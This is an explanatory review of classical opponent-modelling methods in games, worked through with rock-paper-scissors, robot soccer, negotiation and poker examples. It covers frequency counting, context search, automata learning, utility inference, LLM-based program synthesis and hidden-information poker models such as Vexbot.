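# Classical methods of opponent modelling in games

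## What an opponent model is and what it assumes

Opponent modelling means trying to predict how another player in a game will behave from what that player has done so far. The player who makes the prediction, the modeller, usually wants to use it to choose better moves. Researchers have built opponent models for chess, poker, simulated robot soccer, automated negotiation and commercial video games. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace the idea to the early days of game theory, when it was a way to compute the solutions of games.

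Early chess programs mostly planned against a worst-case opponent who never errs, rather than modelling the actual one. This is safe, but it misses chances to exploit an opponent who does err. Real players have biases and limited time to think, and a program that models their particular weaknesses can beat them by a larger margin than one that assumes perfect play.

### Rock-paper-scissors as a repeated game

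Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to work through by hand. Two players choose at the same time. Paper beats rock, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper. A win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. The table gives the score of the player who picks the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
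| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In a repeated game, the same players meet for many rounds and remember what happened, so they have information about each other that strangers playing once lack. The history is the record of states, moves and observations up to the present round. In rock-paper-scissors it is a list of move pairs, while in poker it also includes the cards on the table and the bets.

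A strategy, or policy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. In rock-paper-scissors, "always play rock" is a strategy, and so is "play each move with probability one third, whatever has happened". The history contains only the moves played, not the probabilities behind them. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) includes this restriction in its definition of a repeated game, where players know their own mixing probabilities but see only the moves the others played.

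If the modeller knew the opponent's strategy, the game would reduce to a single-player problem of choosing a strategy with the highest expected payoff against it (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009, *Multiagent Systems*). A strategy that does this is called a best response. For example, the best response to "always rock" is "always paper", which has a payoff of 1 per round.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In rock-paper-scissors, no pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium, because at least one player would always gain by switching. The only equilibrium has both players choosing each move with probability 1/3. Against a player who does this, any move wins a third of the time and loses a third of the time. Every strategy is therefore a best response, and the equilibrium player breaks even on average against any opponent.

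Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that safety. It is the amount a strategy loses, compared with equilibrium play, to the opponent that counters it best. Equilibrium play earns zero here, so exploitability is the loss per round to that opponent. It is 0 for the even mixture and 1 for "always paper", which loses every round to scissors. Any other deterministic rule also has an exploitability of 1, since an opponent who has worked it out wins every round.

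### Two opponents worth modelling

The rock-leaning player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, whatever the history. Paper beats the rocks, draws with the papers and loses to the scissors, so it earns

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × (−1) = 0.25 a round.

Rock earns 0 and scissors −0.25, so the best response is to play paper every time. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, one lost round cancels the expected gain from four rounds.

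The other opponent, the copier, repeats the modeller's previous move with probability 0.8 and plays each of the other two with probability 0.1. If the modeller has just played rock, paper wins with probability 0.8, draws with probability 0.1 and loses with probability 0.1, for an expected score of 0.7. The same calculation applies after any move, so the best response is to play whatever beats one's own last move: rock, paper, scissors, rock and so on. Any fixed mixture of moves, played regardless of the history, averages zero against the copier. Always playing rock, for instance, draws 80% of the rounds, wins 10% and loses 10%.

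Both opponents are plausible. Psychological work reviewed in *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa, 2026) shows that people asked to produce random sequences alternate too often and avoid long runs. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) analysed an experiment in which 218 people each played 300 rounds against one of seven programs. One program, much like the copier, repeated the player's previous move 90% of the time. Against the four simplest programs, including this one, people won between 58% and 67% of rounds, compared with 33% by chance and about 90% for someone who knew the rule.

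Over a long match, a program that predicts its opponent's moves can score well above equilibrium play. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) collected 43 programs from tournaments of the early 2000s and had them play matches of 1,000 rounds. Against this population, the equilibrium strategy of choosing each move at random with equal probability scored an average of 0, and always playing rock scored −610. The best entrant, Greenberg, which predicts its opponents' moves, averaged +288. Some of the 43 programs were weak on purpose, so this figure somewhat overstates Greenberg's strength.

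### The definition, and why it covers partners

An opponent model is a function from the observed history of play to a prediction about another player, which may concern their next move, class (such as "aggressive") or goal. Suppose the rock-leaning player has so far shown 21 rocks, 9 papers and 10 scissors. A model that reports past frequencies predicts rock with probability 0.525, paper with 0.225 and scissors with 0.25. The best response to that prediction is paper, which is also the best response to the player's actual strategy. A useful model of the copier instead needs the modeller's own last move as input.

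An opponent model is separate from how its predictions are used. The modeller can feed move probabilities into a planning procedure, or use a class label to choose a counter-strategy prepared in advance. A chess tutor might use the model only to point out weaknesses in a pupil's play.

Albrecht and Stone explain that the word "opponent" persists from early work, much of which dealt with chess and other competitive games. Nashed and Zilberstein (2022), in *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains*, limit their definition to adversarial games but note that usage has spread to settings where some cooperation is beneficial, such as negotiation. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) also lists fully cooperative tasks among the applications.

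The wider usage seems right because the definition doesn't require a conflict of interest. For example, a soccer robot that joins an established team without any prior agreement has to work out from its teammates' movements which set play they are running and which role is free. This is also prediction from observed history. Methods that infer intentions, unlike those that only track moves, do have to take goals into account, because a player drifting to the left wing may be opening a passing lane if he is a teammate and closing one if he is a rival.

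### Four families of methods

Policy reconstruction predicts the probabilities of the opponent's next actions. It assumes a form for the model, such as "the next move depends on the last one", and fits the model's parameters to the observed moves.

Opponent classification predicts a label. It needs a fixed set of labels and, usually, recorded games to train the classifier before play begins.

In type-based reasoning, the modeller starts with a list of types, each a complete strategy that the opponent might be using. It keeps a probability distribution over these types, updates the distribution after each observed move, and uses it to predict the opponent's actions.

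Recursive reasoning predicts an opponent's next action by simulating how the opponent reasons about the modeller. It assumes that the opponent chooses well given its beliefs, and it has to stop the nesting of "I think that you think" at some fixed depth.

Albrecht and Stone's survey covers three further groups of methods: those that infer goals and plans, those that represent the opponent's decision problem as a graph, and those that model whole teams at once.

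### What the methods assume

Nearly all of this work assumes that the opponent's strategy has a weakness and that a more accurate model will lead to better play. Nashed and Zilberstein call this assumption so universal that authors rarely state it. They complain that many studies never test it, reporting how well a model predicts but not whether the predictions won any games. Accurate prediction does not always improve play. For example, a perfect model of a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses each move a third of the time gives no advantage, because every reply has the same expected result.

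The methods differ on other points, and Albrecht and Stone organise these differences around P(a | H), the probability that the modelled player chooses action a after history H.

A model may assume that the opponent does not randomise. Such a deterministic player has P(a | H) = 1 for some action after every history. One of the programs in Lanctot and colleagues' collection cycles through rock, paper and scissors, and a modeller who assumes determinism can identify the pattern within a few rounds. The assumption also makes planning easier, because the modeller does not have to average over possible replies. But it rules out both deliberate mixing and mistakes. A modeller who assumed that the copier always copies would be proved wrong after five rounds on average. A deterministic player can also be hard to predict, as with another program in the collection that takes its moves from the digits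 of pi.

A modeller may not need to know whether a player actually randomises. Shoham and Leyton-Brown discuss the penalty kick in soccer, where the kicker may have firmly decided on a side but the goalkeeper still does not know which. On one interpretation, a mixed strategy is the other players' assessment of what someone will do. That interpretation is enough for a modeller, who needs only a probability that fits the evidence.

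A second difference is whether the opponent's rule changes over time. The copier counts as fixed even though its moves vary with the modeller's, because P(a | H) always depends on the latest round alone, and in the same way. Now suppose the rock-leaning player switches after 100 rounds to leaning towards paper, with probabilities of 1/4 for rock, 1/2 for paper and 1/4 for scissors. After another 100 rounds, the total counts will be near 75 rocks, 75 papers and 50 scissors. A modeller who weighs all rounds equally will still prefer paper and expect to gain 0.125 a round from it. Against the new probabilities, paper gains an average of 0 a round, while scissors would gain 0.25.

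Human opponents do seem to shift in this way. Kim and colleagues analysed 108 matches among nine people and measured how often each player chose the move that beats the other's most frequent recent move. When a player did this more often, the other's later moves tended to be more evenly spread, most clearly when they had initially been lopsided. The sample is small and the analysis is correlational, but the pattern is what one would expect if players notice that someone is exploiting their habits.

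The modeller may or may not know the opponent's decision factors, which are the parts of the history that drive its choices. The two running example opponents differ most on this point. If the modeller uses its three moves equally often, the copier also plays each move a third of the time in the long run. Counting only the copier's moves therefore shows an even mixture with nothing to exploit, even though the modeller could gain 0.7 a round. Counting them separately according to the modeller's move in the previous round reveals the pattern immediately. But including everything that might matter is impractical because the number of cases grows too quickly. One past round of rock-paper-scissors can go nine ways, and ten can go about 3.5 billion.

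People run into the same difficulty. In the data that Cross and colleagues analysed, people's win rates fell to about 40% against programs whose next move depended on whether the program had just won, lost or drawn. Against a program that combined the last outcome with its own previous change of move, people won 34% of rounds, no better than chance.

With several opponents, the modeller must also decide whether they choose independently. Independence means that the joint probability of two players' actions after a given history is the product of the separate probabilities: P(a, b | H) = P(a | H) × P(b | H). Players can still respond to each other's past moves under this assumption, because those moves are part of H. The assumption fails when players coordinate in ways the history does not show, such as by agreeing on a plan before the match. For example, two defenders might each cover the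 left side half the time but have agreed always to cover opposite sides. Multiplying the probabilities from separate, perfectly accurate models of the two would predict that they leave one side open in half of all attacks, when in fact they never do. A joint model would capture this coordination, but it must cover every combination of actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of players.

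Methods differ in how much of the play must be observable. In rock-paper-scissors and chess, both players see everything that happens. A robot soccer player often has to infer a pass from where the ball went. In poker, as Ganzfried points out, a call leads to a showdown that reveals both hands, while a fold ends the round with the folder's cards face down.

A three-card game illustrates the difficulty. The deck holds a king, a queen and a jack, and each player gets one card. The modeller has the queen and bets, and the opponent folds. The modeller cannot tell from the history whether the opponent held the king or the jack. Ganzfried represents this uncertainty with an observability function, which maps each way a round can end to the set of endings the player cannot rule out. Here that set has two members. Similarly, an opponent holding the jack cannot tell whether the modeller has the king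 or the queen. Game theorists call such a group of indistinguishable positions an information set. The opponent's strategy assigns one probability to folding with the jack and another to folding with the king, and the modeller has to estimate both from folds that do not show the card.

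## Policy reconstruction from observed moves

The strongest argument for policy reconstruction is that it requires little in advance. The modeller needs no list of strategies the opponent might use, no recorded games to train on, and usually no belief that the opponent plays sensibly. The modeller can start with an empty model and improve it every round. If the form of the model can represent the opponent's habits, enough play will reveal them, however strange they are.

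That condition is the difficult part. Albrecht and Stone say the designer must decide which parts of the history the model should use and how it should turn them into a prediction.

### Counting moves

The simplest model uses only how often the opponent has made each move. It comes from fictitious play, which George Brown described in a RAND Corporation report in 1949 and published in 1951. Brown wanted an algorithm for finding the value of a zero-sum game, meaning the average payoff that each side can secure. He imagined two players who each treat the other's past frequencies as probabilities and play a best response to them. In *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger, 2005), the belief after t rounds is an average, y(t), that the player can update one move at a time:

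y(t+1) = t/(t+1) × y(t) + 1/(t+1) × (latest move)

The latest move enters the average as a list with a 1 for the move played and 0 for the others, so rock is (1, 0, 0). After 100 rounds, one more move shifts each probability by less than one percentage point. Berger points out that Brown's players took turns updating their beliefs, whereas in nearly all later work they update at the same time. The order affects whether two such learners converge, but a modeller who only wants to predict an opponent can use the average either way.

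Plain averages behave badly at the start. After a single paper, the model predicts paper with certainty. The Bayesian version avoids this by starting with a few imaginary moves. It uses a Dirichlet distribution, which spreads belief over all the possible mixtures of rock, paper and scissors. Quaeghebeur (2003), in *Fictitious play*, treats this as the classical form of the method. The distribution has one positive number m for each move, and the density it assigns to a mixture (p₁, p₂, p₃) is proportional to

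p₁^(m₁−1) × p₂^(m₂−1) × p₃^(m₃−1).

If the opponent plays rock, Bayes' rule multiplies this by p₁, the probability of rock, which raises the first exponent by one. The whole update therefore consists of adding 1 to the count for the observed move. If every count starts at α, and the opponent has played a move n times in t rounds, the predicted probability of that move is

(α + n) / (3α + t).

The table shows a modeller with α = 1 over eight rounds against the rock-leaning player, who happens to play rock four times and each of the other moves twice.

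| Round | Counts (R, P, S) | Prediction (R, P, S) | Modeller plays | Opponent plays | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | Paper (all tie) | Paper | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | Scissors | Rock | −1 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 1 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | Paper | Rock | +1 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 | Paper | Scissors | −1 |
| 5 | 3, 2, 2 | 0.43, 0.29, 0.29 | Paper | Rock | +1 |
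| 6 | 4, 2, 2 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | Paper | Paper | 0 |
| 7 | 4, 3, 2 | 0.44, 0.33, 0.22 | Paper | Scissors | −1 |
| 8 | 4, 3, 3 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | Paper | Rock | +1 |

The opponent opens with paper, which misleads the modeller into playing scissors in round 2. From round 3 on, the modeller always plays paper, the right reply. It still only breaks even, because an expected gain of 0.25 a round is too small to show reliably in eight rounds.

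The choice of α matters less as play goes on. After the 40 rounds in the earlier example (21 rocks, 9 papers and 10 scissors), the model with α = 1 gives rock a probability of 0.51, close to the raw frequency of 0.525. With α = 10 it gives 0.44, so the modeller would still play paper but expect to gain less from it. The starting counts can differ between moves, and Ganzfried suggests setting them from historical data if available. Albrecht and Stone describe a poker program by Ganzfried and Sandholm that starts from the opponent's equilibrium strategy and gradually shifts towards the observed frequencies, so it plays at first as if the opponent were competent.

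The modeller can choose its move using only the mean of the Dirichlet distribution. Ganzfried relies on a theorem that the expected payoff against a distribution over opponent strategies equals the payoff against the mean of that distribution. Suppose the modeller thinks the opponent is equally likely to be an "always rock" player or an "always scissors" player. Its best move this round is rock, as it would be against one player who tosses a coin between the two. The cases differ in a longer match, because the modeller could tell from a single observed move which of the two fixed players it is facing.

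If the opponent's move probabilities are fixed, the predictions approach them as observations accumulate, by the law of large numbers. Ganzfried notes that the same method works in games like chess, with a separate set of counts at each decision point. It fails in poker because hidden cards can leave the modeller unsure which count to increase.

### Counting in context

All this assumes that the opponent's probabilities are the same in every round. The copier's are not. Suppose the modeller plays each move 20 times, and the copier's replies in the following rounds match its probabilities exactly:

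| Modeller's previous move | Copier plays rock | Copier plays paper | Copier plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Paper | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| Scissors | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| **Total** | **20** | **20** | **20** |

The plain model uses only the bottom row and predicts 1/3 for each move. A conditional model keeps a separate set of counts for each of the other rows. With α = 1, it predicts that after the modeller plays rock, the copier will play rock with probability 17/23, or 0.74, and each of the other two moves with probability 0.13. Paper then has an expected score of 0.61, not far below the true value of 0.7.

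A modeller that best-responds to plain counts would not play its moves equally often, so its results against the copier are slightly more complicated. It repeats one move, say paper, until the copier has played paper often enough to make scissors the best response. In the round when it switches, the copier will probably still play paper, so the modeller expects to gain 0.7. It then repeats scissors, which averages zero. As the totals grow, the best response takes longer to change, so the profitable switches become rarer and the average gain approaches zero. The model never represents the rule that would let the modeller win most rounds.

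Conditioning on something that doesn't affect the opponent's play leaves less data for each estimate. Against the rock-leaning player, a model conditioned on the modeller's last move keeps three sets of move frequencies that all approach the same values, each based on about a third of the observations.

Researchers have conditioned their predictions on many kinds of information. Albrecht and Stone's examples include programs that count an agent's replies to the modeller's own action, and one that predicts a computer user's next command from the previous one. *Learning Against Opponents with Bounded Memory* (Powers and Shoham, 2005) studies opponents whose choices depend on a limited stretch of recent play.

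If the model uses the past n observations and each can take m values, there are up to mⁿ contexts, each with its own action probabilities to learn. In rock-paper-scissors, each round has nine possible pairs of moves, so three past rounds give 729 contexts, and a match of 1,000 rounds would provide fewer than two observations per context on average. Most of these contexts would be redundant against an opponent that only copies one earlier move, but the modeller does not know in advance which move that is.

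### Searching for the right context

Jensen, Boley and colleagues proposed ELPH, an algorithm that tries many contexts at once and discards the unhelpful ones, in *Rapid On-line Temporal Sequence Prediction by an Adaptive Agent* (2005). They illustrate the problem of choosing a context with the sequence A B A C A B A C A. Based on the last letter alone, B and C are equally likely to come next, but based on the last two, the next letter is clearly B, because B has always followed C A.

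ELPH remembers the last seven observations. Whenever a new one arrives, it forms all 127 non-empty subsets of the seven and records, for each, that the new observation followed that pattern. A pattern can have gaps, such as "rock two rounds ago, whatever happened in the last round". ELPH then measures how consistent each pattern's record is by its entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the observations that have followed the pattern and p is the share of each. A pattern that has always led to the same result has an entropy of 0. Three results with equal shares give about 1.58 bits. ELPH deletes patterns whose entropy exceeds a threshold. To predict, it looks at the surviving patterns that match the current memory, picks the one with the lowest entropy and predicts its most frequent result.

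Ranking patterns by lowest entropy would favour those that have occurred only once, since they are always perfectly consistent. ELPH therefore adds one imaginary contrary result to each pattern's record when ranking. This raises the entropy of a pattern seen once from 0 to 1 bit, but that of a pattern seen ten times with the same result only to 0.44 bits.

Jensen and colleagues tested ELPH on artificial sequences of 1,000 symbols. When the underlying process was fixed and moderately random, it did somewhat worse than simple counts conditioned on the last symbol, because the pruning threw away useful information. It did much better when the process kept switching between two nearly deterministic rules. If each rule lasted more than about 15 symbols, ELPH predicted over 90% of the symbols correctly.

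A program using ELPH also played rock-paper-scissors against people. One copy of ELPH looked for patterns in the person's moves and another for responses to the program's own moves, and the program used the prediction with the lower entropy. In a match presented as typical, it gained an advantage after 35 to 40 plays. The paper reports success in a number of matches but gives no totals, so this is weak evidence about people in general.

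In the running examples, the copier's replies to a given move have an entropy of 0.92 bits, so ELPH would usually keep the right pattern under the 1-bit threshold used in the tests with changing rules. The rock-leaning player's moves have an entropy of 1.5 bits in every context. ELPH would delete any pattern whose recorded frequencies came to reflect the player's true probabilities, and would be left with patterns that looked regular by chance. A threshold on certainty can therefore miss an opponent who is unpredictable from round to round but can still be exploited for an average of 0.25 a round.

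*Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2010) introduced CMLeS, an algorithm that chooses how many past rounds to condition on by comparing the predictions of different context lengths. In Albrecht and Stone's account, the modeller keeps counts of the opponent's moves conditioned on the last n rounds, the last n−1, and so on. The longest context is the safest, since it contains everything the shorter ones do, but it is the slowest to learn. The modeller therefore uses the shortest context whose predictions do not differ much from those of the longest.

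With a maximum of three rounds of context, the method uses one round against the copier. The copier's reply to rock doesn't depend on what happened two or three rounds ago, so one round predicts as well as three, but using none changes the prediction substantially, from 0.8 to 1/3. Against the rock-leaning player, the method uses no context, and the plain counts then lead it to play paper. The rule handles both examples because it depends on whether context changes the prediction, not on how certain the prediction is.

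The method needs a limit on how far back the opponent looks. Chakraborty and Stone (2013) guarantee payoffs close to those of a best response against opponents whose memory is no longer than a known bound. This excludes a player who follows fictitious play, because its next move depends on counts from the whole match. Albrecht and Stone note that essentially the same method can condition on features calculated from the history, such as those counts, but then someone has to propose the features.

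### Borrowing from similar situations

A table of counts cannot predict the opponent's move in a context that has not occurred before. This is a minor problem in rock-paper-scissors, where contexts recur, but in soccer the players and the ball are never in exactly the same positions twice. Case-based reasoning stores past situations with the actions the opponent took in them, then predicts the action in a new situation from the most similar stored cases.

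Suppose a modeller has seen a striker twice. At 10 metres from goal, with the nearest defender 5 metres away, the striker shot. At 25 metres, with a defender 2 metres away, the striker passed. Now the striker is 12 metres out with a defender 2 metres away. A simple measure of similarity is 1/(1 + d), where d is the sum of the differences in the two distances. The first case differs by 2 + 3 = 5, so its similarity is 1/6. The second differs by 13 + 0 = 13, so its similarity is 1/14. Weighting each case by its similarity gives a 70% chance of a shot.

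The result depends heavily on the similarity function. If the modeller weights a metre of defender distance ten times as heavily as a metre of distance from goal, the totals become 32 and 13, and the same two cases give a 70% chance of a pass. The modeller now makes assumptions about the opponent by choosing these weights rather than by choosing the context.

Some researchers have also tried to learn the weights. In robot soccer, Steffens adjusted them to the modelled player's goal, using a diagram of which sub-goals depend on which features of the field. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy weighted cases by recency as well as similarity, so that predictions could adapt to a player whose habits change. Albrecht and Stone, who survey both, add that storage and retrieval also become problems as cases accumulate. Remedies include organising the search as a tree and deleting some cases.

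### Learning a finite automaton

Another way to avoid a huge table is to assume that the opponent is a small deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. In each state it makes one move, and the modeller's move determines which state comes next. An opponent that always repeats the modeller's last move needs three states, one for each move.

Automata can also represent dependencies that no fixed window of recent rounds captures. For example, an opponent might play rock until the modeller has played scissors twice, however far apart, and paper from then on. An automaton can represent this opponent with three states, for zero, one, and two or more scissors played so far. A model that looks back only ten rounds will fail to predict the switch to paper if the first scissors came twenty rounds ago.

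In the 1990s Carmel and Markovitch developed a method for learning such machines during play. According to Albrecht and Stone, it checks after each observed action whether the current automaton would have predicted that action. If not, it changes the automaton to account for the observation, for instance by adding states or arrows between them, and it looks for the smallest automaton that fits everything seen so far. A simplified run against a perfect copier, which happens to open with rock, goes like this:

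1. The opponent plays rock. The modeller creates one state, A, which plays rock, and assumes that the machine stays in its current state unless shown otherwise. The modeller plays paper in this round.
2. The automaton predicts rock, but the opponent plays paper. The modeller adds a state B, which plays paper, with an arrow from A to B for the case where the modeller plays paper. The modeller plays paper again.
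3. The automaton stays in B and predicts paper. The opponent plays paper, so nothing changes. The modeller plays rock.
4. The automaton predicts paper, but the opponent plays rock. State A already plays rock, so an arrow from B back to A is enough. The modeller plays scissors.
5. The automaton predicts rock, but the opponent plays scissors. The modeller adds a third state, C, which plays scissors, and an arrow to it from A.

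After five rounds the automaton has the right number of states, and no smaller one fits the observed moves. But a three-state machine needs nine transitions, one for each combination of a state and a move by the modeller, and only four of them have been observed. The other five are based on the assumption that the machine stays in the same state, which is right for two of them and wrong for three. An automaton can therefore fit every past move and still be wrong, so the modeller has to try different moves to find the errors.

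Finding the smallest consistent automaton is also hard in general. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Albrecht and Stone note that the same is true of the approximate version.

Randomness causes more trouble in practice. The copier in the running example departs from its rule in one round out of five. A method that requires the automaton to match every observed move adds structure to explain each departure, so the automaton keeps growing without predicting any better. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz instead used automata with probabilistic actions and a Bayesian prior over all such machines, so that some observations can be explained by chance.

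### Inferring what the opponent wants

None of these models represents why the opponent acts as it does. Utility reconstruction assumes that the opponent is maximising a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score, and infers that function from the opponent's choices. It makes more assumptions than other policy reconstruction methods, but it can predict the opponent's choices in situations unlike any seen before.

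In a negotiation over price and delivery time, the modeller might assume that the opponent's utility is w × (price score) + (1 − w) × (delivery score), with an unknown weight w between 0 and 1. If the opponent prefers an offer with scores (0.9, 0.2) to one with (0.5, 0.8), w must be above 0.6. If it then prefers (0.6, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.1), w must also be below about 0.71. The modeller can now predict that the opponent will prefer (0.9, 0.3) to (0.7, 0.5), although neither offer has come up before, because this preference holds for any w above 0.5.

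Chajewska and colleagues derived such constraints from observed play and used a Bayesian prior to choose among the utility functions that satisfied them. Hindriks and Tykhonov divided the possible weights in a negotiation into a finite set and updated the probability of each after every bid. For games such as checkers, Carmel and Markovitch also had to estimate how many moves ahead the opponent searched, because a shallow search that evaluates positions well and a deep search that evaluates them poorly can lead to the same move. As Albrecht and Stone describe it, their method fits a set of weights for each possible search depth through a series of small improvements, then keeps the depth and weights that best explain the opponent's moves.

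The assumption that the opponent is rational limits where inferring a utility function helps. In rock-paper-scissors, the modeller already knows that the opponent wants to win, but that does not explain why an opponent plays rock half the time. Adding a private liking for rock to the utility function is not enough, because a strict maximiser with that liking would play rock every time. To fit such a player, the model must also allow for error.

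### Neural networks and program code

Neural networks can replace the tables and automata. In behaviour cloning, researchers train a network to reproduce the actions in a record of play. This is still policy reconstruction, with the network's adjustable weights used instead of counts. A recurrent network, which updates an internal memory after each observation, can also learn which parts of the history to keep, but it usually needs many examples, and the result is hard to interpret.

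Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, returned to an approach closer to Carmel and Markovitch's automata. Their system, ROTE, gives a large language model a record of an agent's behaviour and asks for many short Python programs that would explain that behaviour. It instructs the model to assume that the agent moves between a finite number of internal states. ROTE then weights the programs by Bayes' rule. Each program predicts one action, and ROTE assigns that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. A wrong prediction therefore makes a program less likely without ruling it out, which removes the main weakness of the consistency check.

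Both running examples have this form. The copier is "repeat the other player's last move" with ε = 0.2, and the rock-leaning player is "play rock" with ε = 0.5. Suppose that over ten rounds the copying program predicts eight moves correctly and "play rock" predicts three. With ε = 0.2 for both programs, each correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.8 and each error multiplies it by 0.1. The copying program ends up 8⁵, or about 33,000, times as likely as "play rock", before any adjustment for program length.

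Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world where agents followed ten hand-written scripts, such as patrolling or collecting blocks of one colour. ROTE predicted their actions more accurately than a recurrent network trained by behaviour cloning on about 900 recorded runs. After watching an agent for 20 steps, it also predicted that agent's behaviour on a new map better than the alternatives did, though less accurately than on the original map. It predicted human players about as well as other people did, but the players had been asked to act out the same ten scripts, which limits how general this result is. In a household simulator with more varied tasks, ROTE's predictions were significantly worse when its programs had to follow a strict finite-state form than when the code was open-ended.

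*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) applies a similar check-and-repair procedure to puzzle answers rather than game moves. A language model edits an existing program until it reproduces the answer someone gave to a visual puzzle. For larger answers, the method accepts a program that gets up to two cells wrong.

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs*, applied program search to rock-paper-scissors. Their data included about 129,000 choices by 411 people playing against 15 programs, and matching games played by four language models. One of these models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also repeatedly rewrote candidate programs, and the search favoured those that predicted held-out choices well and were easy to read. The best programs predicted the human data about as well as a recurrent network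 did. They predicted better than the network for three of the four language models, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the network's tendency to overfit. Wang and colleagues then picked the simplest program that came within a small margin of the best, much as Chakraborty and Stone pick the shortest adequate context.

The programs Wang and colleagues selected model the opponent by counting moves. The program fitted to people tracks how often the opponent has played each move, as in fictitious play. Those fitted to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro condition the counts on the previous move, and the one for GPT 5.1 uses an even larger table of counts. These three language models also won more often than people did. Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses that fit the data, not as proof of how anyone decides. The program fitted to people also learns the value of each move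 separately for every combination of moves in the previous round. This could explain how people beat a program that copies them, which the counts alone would not, because a player can learn these values without predicting the copier's next move.

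## Reconstructing a strategy when part of the play is hidden

Modelling an opponent with counts, automata or neural networks requires knowing the situation in which the opponent moved, but a fold in poker leaves the opponent's cards hidden. In Van der Kleij's thesis on Monte Carlo tree search for poker, a player's cards stayed hidden in over 90% of games.

### Why revealed hands mislead

One simple response is to count only the hands that the opponent shows. Consider again the three-card game with a king, a queen and a jack. The modeller holds the jack and bets as a bluff. The opponent is equally likely to hold the king or the queen, and it calls with every king and half its queens. This opponent comes from Schauenberg (2006), in *Opponent Modelling and Search in Poker*. In 100 such hands, the average outcome is:

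| Opponent's card | Hands dealt | Calls (card shown) | Folds (card hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Queen | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| **Total** | **100** | **75** | **25** |

The modeller sees the opponent's queen only when the opponent calls, so it estimates that the opponent always calls with a queen. The true probability is 0.5. More play doesn't help, because the modeller never sees the hands that would lower the estimate. It would conclude that bluffing never works, when it works one time in four.

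The modeller does know that 25 folds took place. If it divides them equally between the two cards, it estimates that the opponent folds 20% of its kings and 33% of its queens. At those rates, a fold is more likely to have come from a queen, so the modeller can reassign 9.4 of the folds to the king and 15.6 to the queen. Another pass gives 7.3 and 17.7, and further passes approach the true division of 0 and 25. This procedure is called expectation-maximisation, and Van der Kleij used a version of it to estimate hidden cards. It works here because the modeller knows that the opponent gets each card half the time.

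### Counting what the modeller can see

Schauenberg instead counts only things that the modeller always observes. Such a model might record that after the modeller bets with a jack, the opponent folds 25% of the time and shows a king in two thirds of the showdowns. Every hand updates the model, whether or not the opponent's cards are shown. These are also exactly the numbers a program needs to choose a move: how often the opponent will fold, and how often the program will win if the opponent stays in.

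However, the counts can describe an impossible opponent. Suppose the opponent calls the first four bluffs and shows a king each time, which happens once in 16 runs of four bluffs. The counts then imply that it always calls and always has a king. But it is dealt a queen half the time, and it must either fold those queens or call and show them.

*Game-Tree Search with Adaptation in Stochastic Imperfect-Information Games* (Billings, Davidson and colleagues, 2004) introduced Vexbot, a program that uses counts of this kind to play two-player limit Texas hold'em. In this game, each player has two private cards, the players share up to five public ones, and bets have a fixed size. For each sequence of bets, Vexbot records how often the opponent folded, called or raised next, and how strong the opponent's hand was at any showdown. It then searches through the ways the current hand could continue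 and picks the action with the highest expected value.

For example, suppose the pot holds four small bets (the unit of betting). The modeller bets two more and the opponent raises. In past showdowns after this sequence, the opponent was bluffing 20% of the time and had a strong hand 80% of the time. If the modeller has a middling hand, it beats only the bluffs. Calling would make a pot of 12, of which the modeller would have paid 6, so the expected result is

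0.2 × 12 − 6 = −3.6.

Folding loses the 4 small bets the modeller has already paid. Calling is therefore better by 0.4 small bets, even though the modeller will probably lose the hand.

Data is scarce because 6,561 different betting sequences lead to a showdown, and most of them are rare. Vexbot therefore also keeps counts for broader groups of sequences. One grouping uses only the number of bets and raises by each player, and a coarser one uses only the total number of raises, which leaves nine classes. Starting with the exact sequence, Vexbot gives each level with n observations a share 1 − 0.95ⁿ of the weight not yet assigned, so the broader groups matter less as exact observations accumulate. With 5 observations of the exact sequence, 20 in the next group and 75 in the one after that, the weights are about 23%, 50% and 27%, and the coarsest level gets the remaining 0.6%.

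Vexbot also discounts old data. Before adding an observation, it multiplies the existing totals for that situation by a factor such as 0.95, so the last 20 observations carry about 64% of the weight. This would help against the rock-leaning player who switches to paper after 100 rounds, because after another 100 rounds the old data would carry less than 1% of the weight. But the estimate would never rest on more than a few dozen observations' worth of data, so it would remain noisy against an opponent who does not change.

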